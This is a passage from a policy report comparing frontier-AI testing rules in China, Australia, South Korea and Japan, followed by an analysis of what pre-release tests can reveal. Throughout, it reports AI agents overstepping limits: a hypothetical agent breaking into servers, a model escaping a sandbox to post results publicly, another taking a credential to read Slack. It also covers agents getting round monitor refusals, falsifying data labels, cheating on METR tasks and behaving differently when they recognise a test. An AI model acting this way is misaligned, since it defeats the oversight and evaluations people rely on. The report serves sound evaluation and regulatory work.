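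According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 proposes that people should keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers should build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also proposes grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. A circuit breaker might cut off Larkmoor's agent from the network as soon as it tried a password nobody had given it. That would limit the damage, but a company can install a circuit breaker without finding out how often its agent would trigger it.

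The framework is not binding, but it may lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn it into technical standards much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into rules. Four months after the first version appeared, Chinese officials had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the autumn of 2025.

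A standard on loss of control may take longer to write than one on labels. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes between a system ceasing to follow set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. The first could easily happen without the second in Larkmoor's case, since an engineer could switch the agent off a minute after it entered the server. Test designers would need to specify which of the two they are measuring.

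In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents and to recover from it. Users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. These duties fit Larkmoor's problem far better than the content test does. But the duty to "improve" sets no minimum standard, so a company could meet it by adding a monitor without measuring the agent's tendencies before release.

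Version 3.0 of the framework, which came out in September 2026, focuses on agents that have excessive permissions, receive malicious instructions or leak passwords, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*. Most of these are ways for an outsider to use an agent against its owner. An agent that oversteps on its own initiative is a different problem, although tighter permissions would help with both.

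| Document | Legal force | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Nothing specific |
| TC260's technical document, 2024 | Supports the filing procedure | A call for caution, without a test |
| National standard on generative AI, 2025 | Recommended | Nothing specific, apart from the rule on backdoors |
| Safety governance framework 2.0, 2025 | Not binding | Human control and circuit breakers |
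| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Government policy that places duties on developers | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| National standard on agent safety | Still a draft; mandatory once adopted | Not yet settled |

The Cybersecurity Law, one of the statutes that set the penalties for breaching the Interim Measures, was amended in January 2026 to cover AI. It now commits the state in general terms to monitoring AI risks and supervising safety, but prescribes no test for developers. China does not yet have a broader AI law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into one, according to The Straits Times.

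### Voluntary testing and open weights

Chinese developers may test for deception even though no law requires it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that include testing their models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further in 2025, publishing a framework for frontier risks and testing a range of models for strategic deception and self-replication, among other things. This was an alignment evaluation in the full sense, but it was the laboratory's own research, and no company had to pass it before releasing a model.

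METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy, and none of them is Chinese. A Chinese company could have a private policy, but customers and researchers could not hold the company to it.

Many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights, which the filing system does not clearly cover. The Interim Measures regulate services, and a laboratory that only publishes weights is arguably not providing one. The duty to file would then fall on each company that builds a public service on the model. If the 2024 rule on foundation models still applies, a laboratory has good reason to file a model it wants Chinese companies to use, but not one meant only for users abroad.

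Version 2.0 of the framework was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights. It notes that criminals can retrain an open model for their own purposes and that a flaw in the original can spread to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer call the remedies unsatisfying because the only countermeasure is a call for stronger assessment of how such flaws spread.

Openness also helps audits, because anyone can examine the model without the developer's permission. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the British AI Security Institute's sandbox (a sealed test environment). The result is concerning, but it is the kind of evidence that a bank of 2,000 questions can't produce.

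### The strictest gate, or a gate for something else

On one reading, China has the strictest pre-release requirements of any jurisdiction discussed so far. A service offered to the public needs an assessment and a filing, the test has numerical limits, and officials can inspect the provider, suspend the service or block it at the border. Companies take such rules seriously. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom features of their Doubao and Qwen assistants days before new rules on humanlike AI services took effect. In California, by comparison, a company could launch a frontier model without outside testing.

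On the other reading, China's compulsory test checks what a model says, not how it tends to behave, so it isn't an alignment audit. A model can pass and still deceive users about what it has done or exceed its authority. The provider may also do all the testing itself, although official review of the filing provides some of the independent scrutiny that a compulsory alignment audit needs.

The second reading is more convincing, and a Chinese regulator's remarks support it. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang Lihong of the CAC explains that as AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the danger shifts from harmful content to autonomous actions. The question banks address the earlier danger, harmful content. Wang also points to frontier models that have escaped their test environments and entered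 real systems.

Chinese officials care about more than censorship. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. China also already has much of the system for compulsory testing that the United States and Britain lack. Officials could add a test of agents' behaviour to the filing procedure without first winning a vote in a divided legislature, and every new public service would then have to undergo it.

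The mandatory standard on agent safety is the obvious place for such a test. Tse expects it to be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard. To work as an alignment audit, the test would have to place the agent in a realistic network with tools and opportunities to misbehave. The graders would need the full logs, and the provider could not be allowed to choose its own examiner. Finding enough examiners could be difficult, since Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. The standard would also have to cover agents that companies use only internally. If it applied only to services that have to file, Larkmoor's Chinese partner could pass the test in February 2027 even though its agent had been breaking into the company's own servers all winter.

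## Australia, South Korea and Japan: from planned compulsory evaluation to voluntary guidance

Australia, South Korea and Japan all depend heavily on frontier models built abroad, mostly in the United States. Each has to decide how much to ask of developers whose staff and records it can't easily reach. South Korea has imposed safety duties on the largest models since January 2026. Australia plans to make independent evaluation compulsory but has no bill yet, and Japan relies on voluntary guidance. As of early December 2026, none of the three required anyone outside Larkmoor to examine what its agent does unprompted.

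### Australia's announcement of 10 November

Australia's policy changed quickly in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) traces the change to a speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 15 July. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI five weeks later. The subject became urgent in September, when the government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June.

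On 10 November, Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
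- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The duties would cover every frontier company that wishes to operate in Australia, according to the ministers' statement in the trade publication iTnews. It would therefore not matter where Larkmoor trained its model.

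The third duty goes further than the text of the EU's AI Act, which lets a developer do all its testing itself. But it only requires developers to allow an evaluation, which is weaker than requiring them to undergo one. If the law copied the announcement's wording and nobody asked to do an evaluation, Larkmoor would comply without one. The bill would also have to say who must start the evaluation, and when.

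Officials expect the AI Safety Institute to carry out the assessments, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. That would make the examiner independent of the developer, as a compulsory alignment audit requires. The work would take skilled testers, and the society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is fair, because even the much larger British institute relies on recruits from the companies it tests.

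### What the proposal leaves undefined

No bill has passed, and none is before parliament. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said the legislation was still being written. Information Age reported that the government expected to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to parliament in 2027. On 1 December, the magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* still gave 2027 as the year for the legislation.

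Larkmoor might not be covered. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", without giving a numerical threshold. Larkmoor's 3 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the compute thresholds in Europe, California and South Korea. But if Australia measured performance instead, Larkmoor could argue that its model was good but well behind the best.

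The announcement also doesn't define the evaluation. It could be a capability evaluation, an alignment evaluation or a check of documents, and could come before release or years after. Piper Alderman raises other open questions, including how the law would protect trade secrets, how fast "rapidly" is, and whether penalties would reach directors personally. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the defence minister, told reporters that independent assessment of AI models was important, but he spoke of managing the risks of AI "capabilities".

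Some signs suggest that the government also has models' tendencies in mind. On the day of the announcement, it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is for officials to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour. Another raises the idea of a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty and sets no start date.

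The offence could give companies a reason to commission alignment audits even if no statute required them. If Larkmoor's agent broke into an Australian server, the company would want to show a court that it had looked for this behaviour and tried to correct it, and an outside audit would be good evidence of that.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

The parliamentary committee wants a deeper examination than the government has promised. In early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the committee had handed down its final report.

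That report makes 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee envisages embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a lab's systems and activities. The phrase also describes the access Anthropic has granted METR. An evaluator with such access could read the logs of Larkmoor's internal use and find break-ins that no test had provoked, provided the law stopped the company from later withdrawing that access.

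The committee also wants to extend "limited-use protections", which would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had been required to hand over about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This is a sensible compromise for alignment. A developer that finds 3 break-ins in 200 runs has good reason to keep quiet if its report will be used as evidence against it, but without independent investigations, a company could avoid punishment for its worst conduct by reporting it first.

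Larkmoor's engineers and records may all be abroad, where an Australian inspector has no authority. According to Piper Alderman, the committee would therefore let companies that train their models abroad comply through the international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies. Most frontier developers might thus meet the Australian requirement with a British, American or Japanese audit.

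The committee would make early access for Australian agencies a condition of training in Australia. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* says the committee's report supports frontier training in the country. According to Information Age, the government also wants local training because it believes this would give it more "access and influence". But a company that dislikes the conditions can train elsewhere and still sell to Australians. The access condition would apply to Larkmoor only if it covered selling the model, not just training it.

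### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act won support from both the ruling party and the opposition in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The European Union's duties had applied since August 2025, so the claim holds only if the EU is not counted as a country.

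The Act has separate rules for three kinds of AI. Generative AI must meet transparency requirements. "High-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights, needs human oversight and documentation. "High-performance" AI is the category for frontier models. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives its threshold as 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, a third of what Larkmoor's model used.

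Operators of such a system may have to carry out a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout its life cycle, and report on them. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a model can also fall into two categories at once. If a Korean hospital used Larkmoor's agent to help treat patients, the rules for high-impact AI could apply in addition to those for high-performance AI.

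Accounts conflict on the enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details. Cooley took the threshold from the notice that accompanied the draft. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the science ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* states that the final text left out provisions on safety and the duties of providers. Yoo's account looks more reliable, because the Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes the Act as imposing specific obligations on providers, and the safety duty is in Article 32 of the Act itself. Larkmoor would be unwise to rely on a gap in the decree.

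### Whether the Korean Act reaches alignment

Article 32 of the Korean act requires Larkmoor to identify and manage its model's risks, but it does not require an outside audit. It also does not name alignment, deception or loss of control, so the company decides which risks to look for. Larkmoor's plan could include break-ins that the model carries out unprompted, or it could cover only misuse by hackers. The European Act is about as vague, but its code of practice names misalignment and lawlessness.

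The Act also provides for a state AI safety institute and voluntary certification, but neither gives officials the right to take a model and test it before release.

The South Korean ministry can already suspend a service that it considers a safety threat, which would cost Larkmoor far more than any fine. It can also issue corrective orders, inspect premises and compel companies to supply data. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won per violation, roughly $20,000, which Larkmoor earns in less than six minutes. The government has deferred fines until 22 January 2027, five weeks before Larkmoor's launch, unless it extends the grace period.

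Foreign companies above a certain size must also appoint a representative in South Korea. Annual revenue of 1 trillion won is enough to trigger this requirement, and Larkmoor's $2 billion is well above that. The ministry can then serve orders on someone in the country, even when the people who trained the model are on another continent. However, the representative need not know anything about the model and may have to forward every technical question to head office.

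김 (2026) reported in the ZDNet Korea article *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticized the Act in November. Kang argued that it leaves unclear who owes which duties, and that there are too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI acting on its own causes an accident. Larkmoor's break-in would be such a case.

If South Korea required an alignment test, it would probably do so by amending the Basic Act. On 6 November, the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). An alignment test would fit easily into Article 32, which already contains the threshold and names the supervising ministry. But Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that the amendments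 that took effect in July dealt with public purchasing of AI products and help for people who struggle to use AI. Industry was asking for a clearer definition of high-impact AI, so frontier testing does not seem to have been the first concern of either lawmakers or industry.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, to plan national policy. Companies that develop or provide AI products must cooperate with the government's measures. The government studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. The Act sets no compute threshold, requires no testing before release and imposes no fines.

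Suppose Larkmoor's agent broke into a Japanese company's server. Officials could investigate and advise Larkmoor to change the model, but if Larkmoor ignored them, they could not penalise it under the Act. Japan's criminal law forbids unauthorised access to computers but, as in the United States, it is hard to apply to a break-in that nobody intended.

The Japanese government chose this approach partly because the country had been slow to adopt AI. A 2024 white paper from the communications ministry found that about 9 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, against 46 per cent in the United States. Ministers wanted Japan to be an easy place to develop and use the technology, and feared that heavy rules would drive companies away. They also argued that existing laws cover many harms, and that officials can revise guidelines faster than parliament can revise a statute.

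The argument about revision is as strong for Japan as it was for the American states, but the argument about existing laws is weaker. Laws on privacy, copyright or computer crime apply once someone has been harmed, so they don't require anyone to look for dangerous tendencies beforehand. Guidance also works best on companies that expect to deal with the same officials for decades, which is more true of a large Japanese manufacturer than of Larkmoor.

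The technical guidance comes from the Japan AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, first published that September, sets out ten subjects for evaluation:

- toxic output;
- misinformation and manipulation;
- fairness and inclusion;
- high-risk and unintended use;
- privacy;
- security;
- explainability;
- robustness;
- data quality;
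- verifiability.

The item on unintended use mainly concerns what happens when people use a system for something other than its purpose, although it sounds close to alignment. Larkmoor's customers would be using the agent as intended, to repair a program, when it overstepped. A tester could cover all ten subjects and miss this behaviour, though a careful one could test for it under security or robustness. The institute advises evaluators to repeat their work at suitable points rather than test only once before launch. It addresses the guide mainly to the people who manage development and provision, so Larkmoor could follow all of it without bringing in an outside evaluator.

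Japan has pushed for more internationally. In 2023 it led the G7's Hiroshima Process, whose code of conduct calls for developers to combine internal testing with independent external testing. The code includes models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. It is also voluntary, but a company that has publicly reported on how it follows the code would find it awkward to tell Japanese customers that outside testing is impossible.

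### What gives each state a hold over a foreign developer

Foreign developers with closed weights want to sell in Australia, South Korea and Japan, so all three countries could make market access depend on an audit, as China in effect does with its filing. South Korea comes closest, because its ministry can suspend a service already on sale. Australia proposes conditions for companies that wish to operate there. Japan has the largest economy of the three but has so far decided not to make market access depend on an audit.

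A government can credibly threaten to close its market only if it is willing to lose the product. By the time an Australian regulator wants to block the next version of an American model, hospitals and banks may already depend on the current one, and they would quickly complain to ministers. A developer could also delay its launch in one mid-sized country without losing much. It would lose much more by delaying in several at once, so a joint demand from Australia, South Korea and Japan would put far more pressure on it than three separate demands.

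None of this works on open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. A state could instead test these models itself and warn the companies that build on them.

All three governments could immediately use purchasing as a gentler way to encourage audits. A health ministry could refuse to buy any AI agent unless its maker has let an outsider test whether it breaks into computer systems without being told to. This would need no new AI law, but it would directly protect only the government's own systems.

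### What the international network has achieved

The network that the Australian committee would rely on began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

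Its members ran three joint testing exercises up to the middle of 2025. In the first, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, work in several languages, and whether it made up answers about texts it was given. They found that seemingly small differences in method or in how they hosted the model could change the results. This is the most useful finding of the three exercises for anyone who hopes to rely on a foreign audit, because it means two honest teams can test the same model and disagree.

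The second exercise covered ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, so a British test in English is incomplete evidence for a customer in Japan or South Korea. People also still had to check the AI systems that graded the answers. The third exercise examined agents, covering fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The testers found they had to read the whole record of what an agent did, because the final answer could leave out a great deal.

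These are achievements in method, and the third exercise dealt with a subject close to alignment. But the exercises were not audits. The first two used models that were already publicly available, no release depended on the results, and no country committed to accepting another's conclusions.

### What it would take to accept another country's audit

States already recognise each other's security tests in a related field. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, a laboratory in one member country tests the security of a product such as a firewall, and the other members accept the certificate. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United States all belong. Members generally accept only the lower levels of assurance from each other, because deeper tests require more trust in the foreign laboratory and its government. A certificate applies to a fixed version of the product.

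An alignment audit is harder on both counts, because it needs deep access to be worth much and the product keeps changing. Suppose the British institute tested Larkmoor's agent in January 2027 and Australia wanted to rely on the result. The Australian regulator would first have to know that the British had tested the same model Australians would get, with the same tools and instructions. If Larkmoor retrained the model in February, the result might no longer apply.

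The regulator would then need to see what the British institute had tested for, since even a thorough test of hacking skill wouldn't answer Australia's question about unprompted behaviour. The regulator would also need the full findings, which the institute's non-disclosure agreements might prevent it from sharing. The three parties would therefore have to agree before the test that the records could go to Canberra, and on who could see them there. Australia would want to inspect the institute's methods from time to time. It would also want to keep the power to order a repair itself, because if the institute reported break-ins in 3 out of 200 runs, Australia would still have to decide whether to accept them.

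Even with all that in place, Australia may have no foreign audit to recognise, because no foreign law would guarantee a compulsory alignment audit of Larkmoor by March. The British institute tests by agreement, the American centre concentrates on capabilities, and the Illinois audit starts in 2028 and checks compliance. The best candidate would be an outside evaluation under the European code, if Larkmoor signed up to it. Recognition also depends on at least one country doing its own audit instead of waiting for another's.

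Politics is another obstacle. The White House's intervention against the British institute in September 2026 showed that one government can cut off a test that others might have relied on. The Australian committee recorded evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect access, even from close allies. Relying on one institute also spreads its mistakes, because if the British institute missed a tendency, every country that had accepted its report would miss it too.

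Still, separate national audits would be worse for developers and testers. If a dozen countries each demanded one, they would exhaust the few qualified evaluators and probably get shallow audits. The sensible compromise is for countries to accept each other's evidence but draw their own conclusions. Two or three strong teams could examine each new model in depth and share their full records with the other members. Australia, South Korea and Japan would then run short tests in their own languages, on the kinds of system their customers use, and decide what to require. Australia's coming bill would need a clause obliging developers to let foreign evaluators share their findings. Without it, the committee's offshore route could provide only confirmation that a test had been done.

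### What Larkmoor must do by 1 March 2027

| | Australia | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on frontier models | Proposed; bill expected in 2027 | AI Basic Act, in force | AI Promotion Act, in force, without specific duties for frontier models |
| Duty before release | None specific to frontier AI | Risk management and user protection; local representative | None specific to frontier AI |
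| Outside alignment audit | None yet | None | None |
| AI-specific penalty | None yet | Up to 30 million won per violation; possible suspension | None |

In South Korea, Larkmoor doesn't have to wait for the ministry's approval, but it should have its representative and risk management plan ready before the launch. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, published by the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, likewise advises American companies to assess their compliance before entering the market. Larkmoor must also meet the transparency rules for generative AI, and should find out whether any Korean customer plans to use the agent for high-impact work. If it wants the plan to cover alignment, it should include the break-in test and report the 3 runs out of 200 as a risk it is managing.

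In Australia, Larkmoor can launch without any frontier-specific test unless parliament acts much faster than the government expects. Consumer and privacy law apply as they do to any product. The company would be wise to keep its internal-use logs and full test records, because an evaluator under the new standards may ask for them later in the year.

In Japan, Larkmoor has to cooperate with official measures but needs no test, filing or licence to launch, unless the government tightens the Act first. It can work through the safety institute's guide on its own and offer the institute a version of the model. A Japanese customer could ask for more than the state does through a contract that requires an outside test for unprompted break-ins.

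## What a pre-release test can show about later behaviour

A law that requires a test before release relies on the result to predict what the model will do afterwards. Suppose Larkmoor retrains its agent because of the 3 break-ins in 200 runs, and the agent then completes another 200 runs without one. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the sample is small, the agent may have recognised the test, customers will use it in other conditions, and the count depends on how the testers define a break-in.

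### Failures too rare to see

Evaluators can use a clean test result to estimate how high an agent's failure rate could still be. If the agent fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate is still possible, but it would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty.

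After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million runs without a failure. A person who spent five minutes on each record would need about 125 working years to read them all.

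For Larkmoor's 200 clean runs, the bound is 1.5 per cent, the same as the break-in rate in its first test. That first figure was also uncertain, since 3 break-ins in 200 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. If the retraining had changed nothing, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all three break-ins in the 400 runs fell in the first 200. Larkmoor would need many more runs to show that the retraining worked.

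Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how easily a small sample can miss a real tendency. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose Larkmoor does 3,000 runs on 30 simulated networks, 100 on each. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the network's layout, Larkmoor has in effect tested 30 cases, and the agent could still misbehave on about 10 per cent of layouts. In real use, failures come in clusters, because a customer whose set-up provokes a break-in may run the same job a thousand times. One agent can also affect the next, as the British institute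 found in July when agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

Even a large test with no failures covers only the conditions tested. Apollo ran Astra 20,000 more times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The upper bound on the falsification rate in those conditions is 1.5 in 10,000, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo had measured without the explanation. A tester who had used only prompts with the explanation would have concluded that Astra almost never falsifies labels.

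### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test doesn't help predict a model's later behaviour if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. It complicated the 2025 experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions.

Newer models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, by asking which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. These figures are close to an upper limit, because the researchers asked the question outright, and a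 model that can answer it may not think about it unprompted.

Many models refer to being tested without being prompted to. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning referred to being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Given this awareness and the fact that it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way.

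Anthropic's models also sometimes show awareness that they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic described this evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". It reported significantly more verbalized awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Unverbalized awareness is harder to measure. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online research summary, reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and, in about 29 per cent of transcripts, found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test.

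A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so awareness alone doesn't invalidate a result. But some experiments show that awareness can change behaviour a great deal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker more often when it appears to be under evaluation. Adding a line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. The model was made for research, so the result shows that behaviour can depend on whether a model appears to be under evaluation, but not how common this is in commercial models.

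Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, as the British institute cautioned about its simulation. An auditor who finds signs of this awareness therefore can't simply add a safety margin to the measured rate of bad behaviour.

### Different tools, longer tasks and other agents

A model's behaviour also depends on the scaffold around it and the job it is given. OpenAI tested this by giving models the same workplace tasks with and without its confirmation policy, which tells an agent when it must stop and get the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38 per cent of the relevant cases without the policy and 7.4 per cent with it. OpenAI's customers get the policy by default. If Larkmoor's auditor tested the agent with a similar policy and a customer then left it out of their scaffold, the audit could understate the risk fivefold.

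Astra depended less on the policy, and it leaked data at nearly the same rate without the policy (4.3 per cent) as with it (4.5 per cent). So auditors can't assume that an instruction that restrains one model will restrain its successor as much, or that it will prevent every kind of failure.

Results also vary between tests that seem to measure the same tendency. OpenAI designed all of the following tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates of misbehaviour in them don't apply to ordinary use.

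| What the agent met | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety monitor had refused its command | Retrying or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access barrier in a work system | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| An off-limits server beside a very hard hacking task | A substantial attack on the server | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board with improper instructions from other agents | Following them | 52% | 0% |
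| Ambiguous workplace tasks, without the confirmation policy | Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

An auditor who had run only the first and third tests would have concluded that Astra respects limits. In the second, it worked around them nearly one time in five, at least when little was at stake. Six days after publishing its report, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

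Longer tasks can bring out behaviour that doesn't appear in short ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then in limited internal use, that could work on its own for very long periods. In one task, its user told it to post results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had lacked the persistence to get past the same barrier and gave up. A test that stopped after 30 minutes would have passed both the earlier models and the new one, which would still have been looking for a weakness.

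OpenAI paused access to the model because its existing pre-deployment tests had not caught failures like this one. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so an agent could obey a rule in the first hour of a job and break it in the fifth. Larkmoor's customers may leave the agent to repair a large system overnight, so 200 ten-minute test runs would be a poor substitute for a few very long ones.

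Testing an agent alone leaves out the influence of other agents. Astra engaged with the simulated message board in 27 per cent of samples but followed none of the improper instructions. OpenAI had noticed agents that belong to the same user communicating with each other internally, but its tests do not cover this. A customer who runs fifty copies of Larkmoor's agent on one network would be using it in this way.

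### One set of runs, several verdicts

Even when testers have suitable runs, they must decide how to score them, a problem METR faced with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

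GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the results of the same runs under three rules.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
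| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for work it didn't do, but underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures what the model can get done by any means, which may be what matters to someone worried about an attack. Excluding attempts that involve cheating avoids having to choose, but removes several of the longest and most informative tasks.

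If a law barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the first rule, even at the top of the interval, and fail under the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Alignment evaluations have the same weakness, because the rate of misbehaviour they find depends on which acts testers decide to count. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and had another model flag problems by severity. That model flagged 13.62 per cent of tasks for minor problems, such as overstating success, but only 34 tasks, or 0.063 per cent, for serious ones, which OpenAI defines as behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one of these, a user had asked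 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Larkmoor's testers would have to decide whether an attempt with a wrong password counts as a break-in, and whether an entry that the agent reports at once does. They should choose a definition before the runs start and also publish the counts under the other reasonable definitions. Otherwise the company can pick the definition that gives the lowest count.

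### More realistic tests

The most direct way to address these problems is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's replay of internal tasks does this better than most tests. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation unchanged, had the new model take the final turn, and used software to simulate the tools. Auditors get thousands of ordinary situations that no tester would have thought of, and can compare two models on identical tasks.

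The replay was good but not perfect. When a judge model tried to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the two had been indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models.

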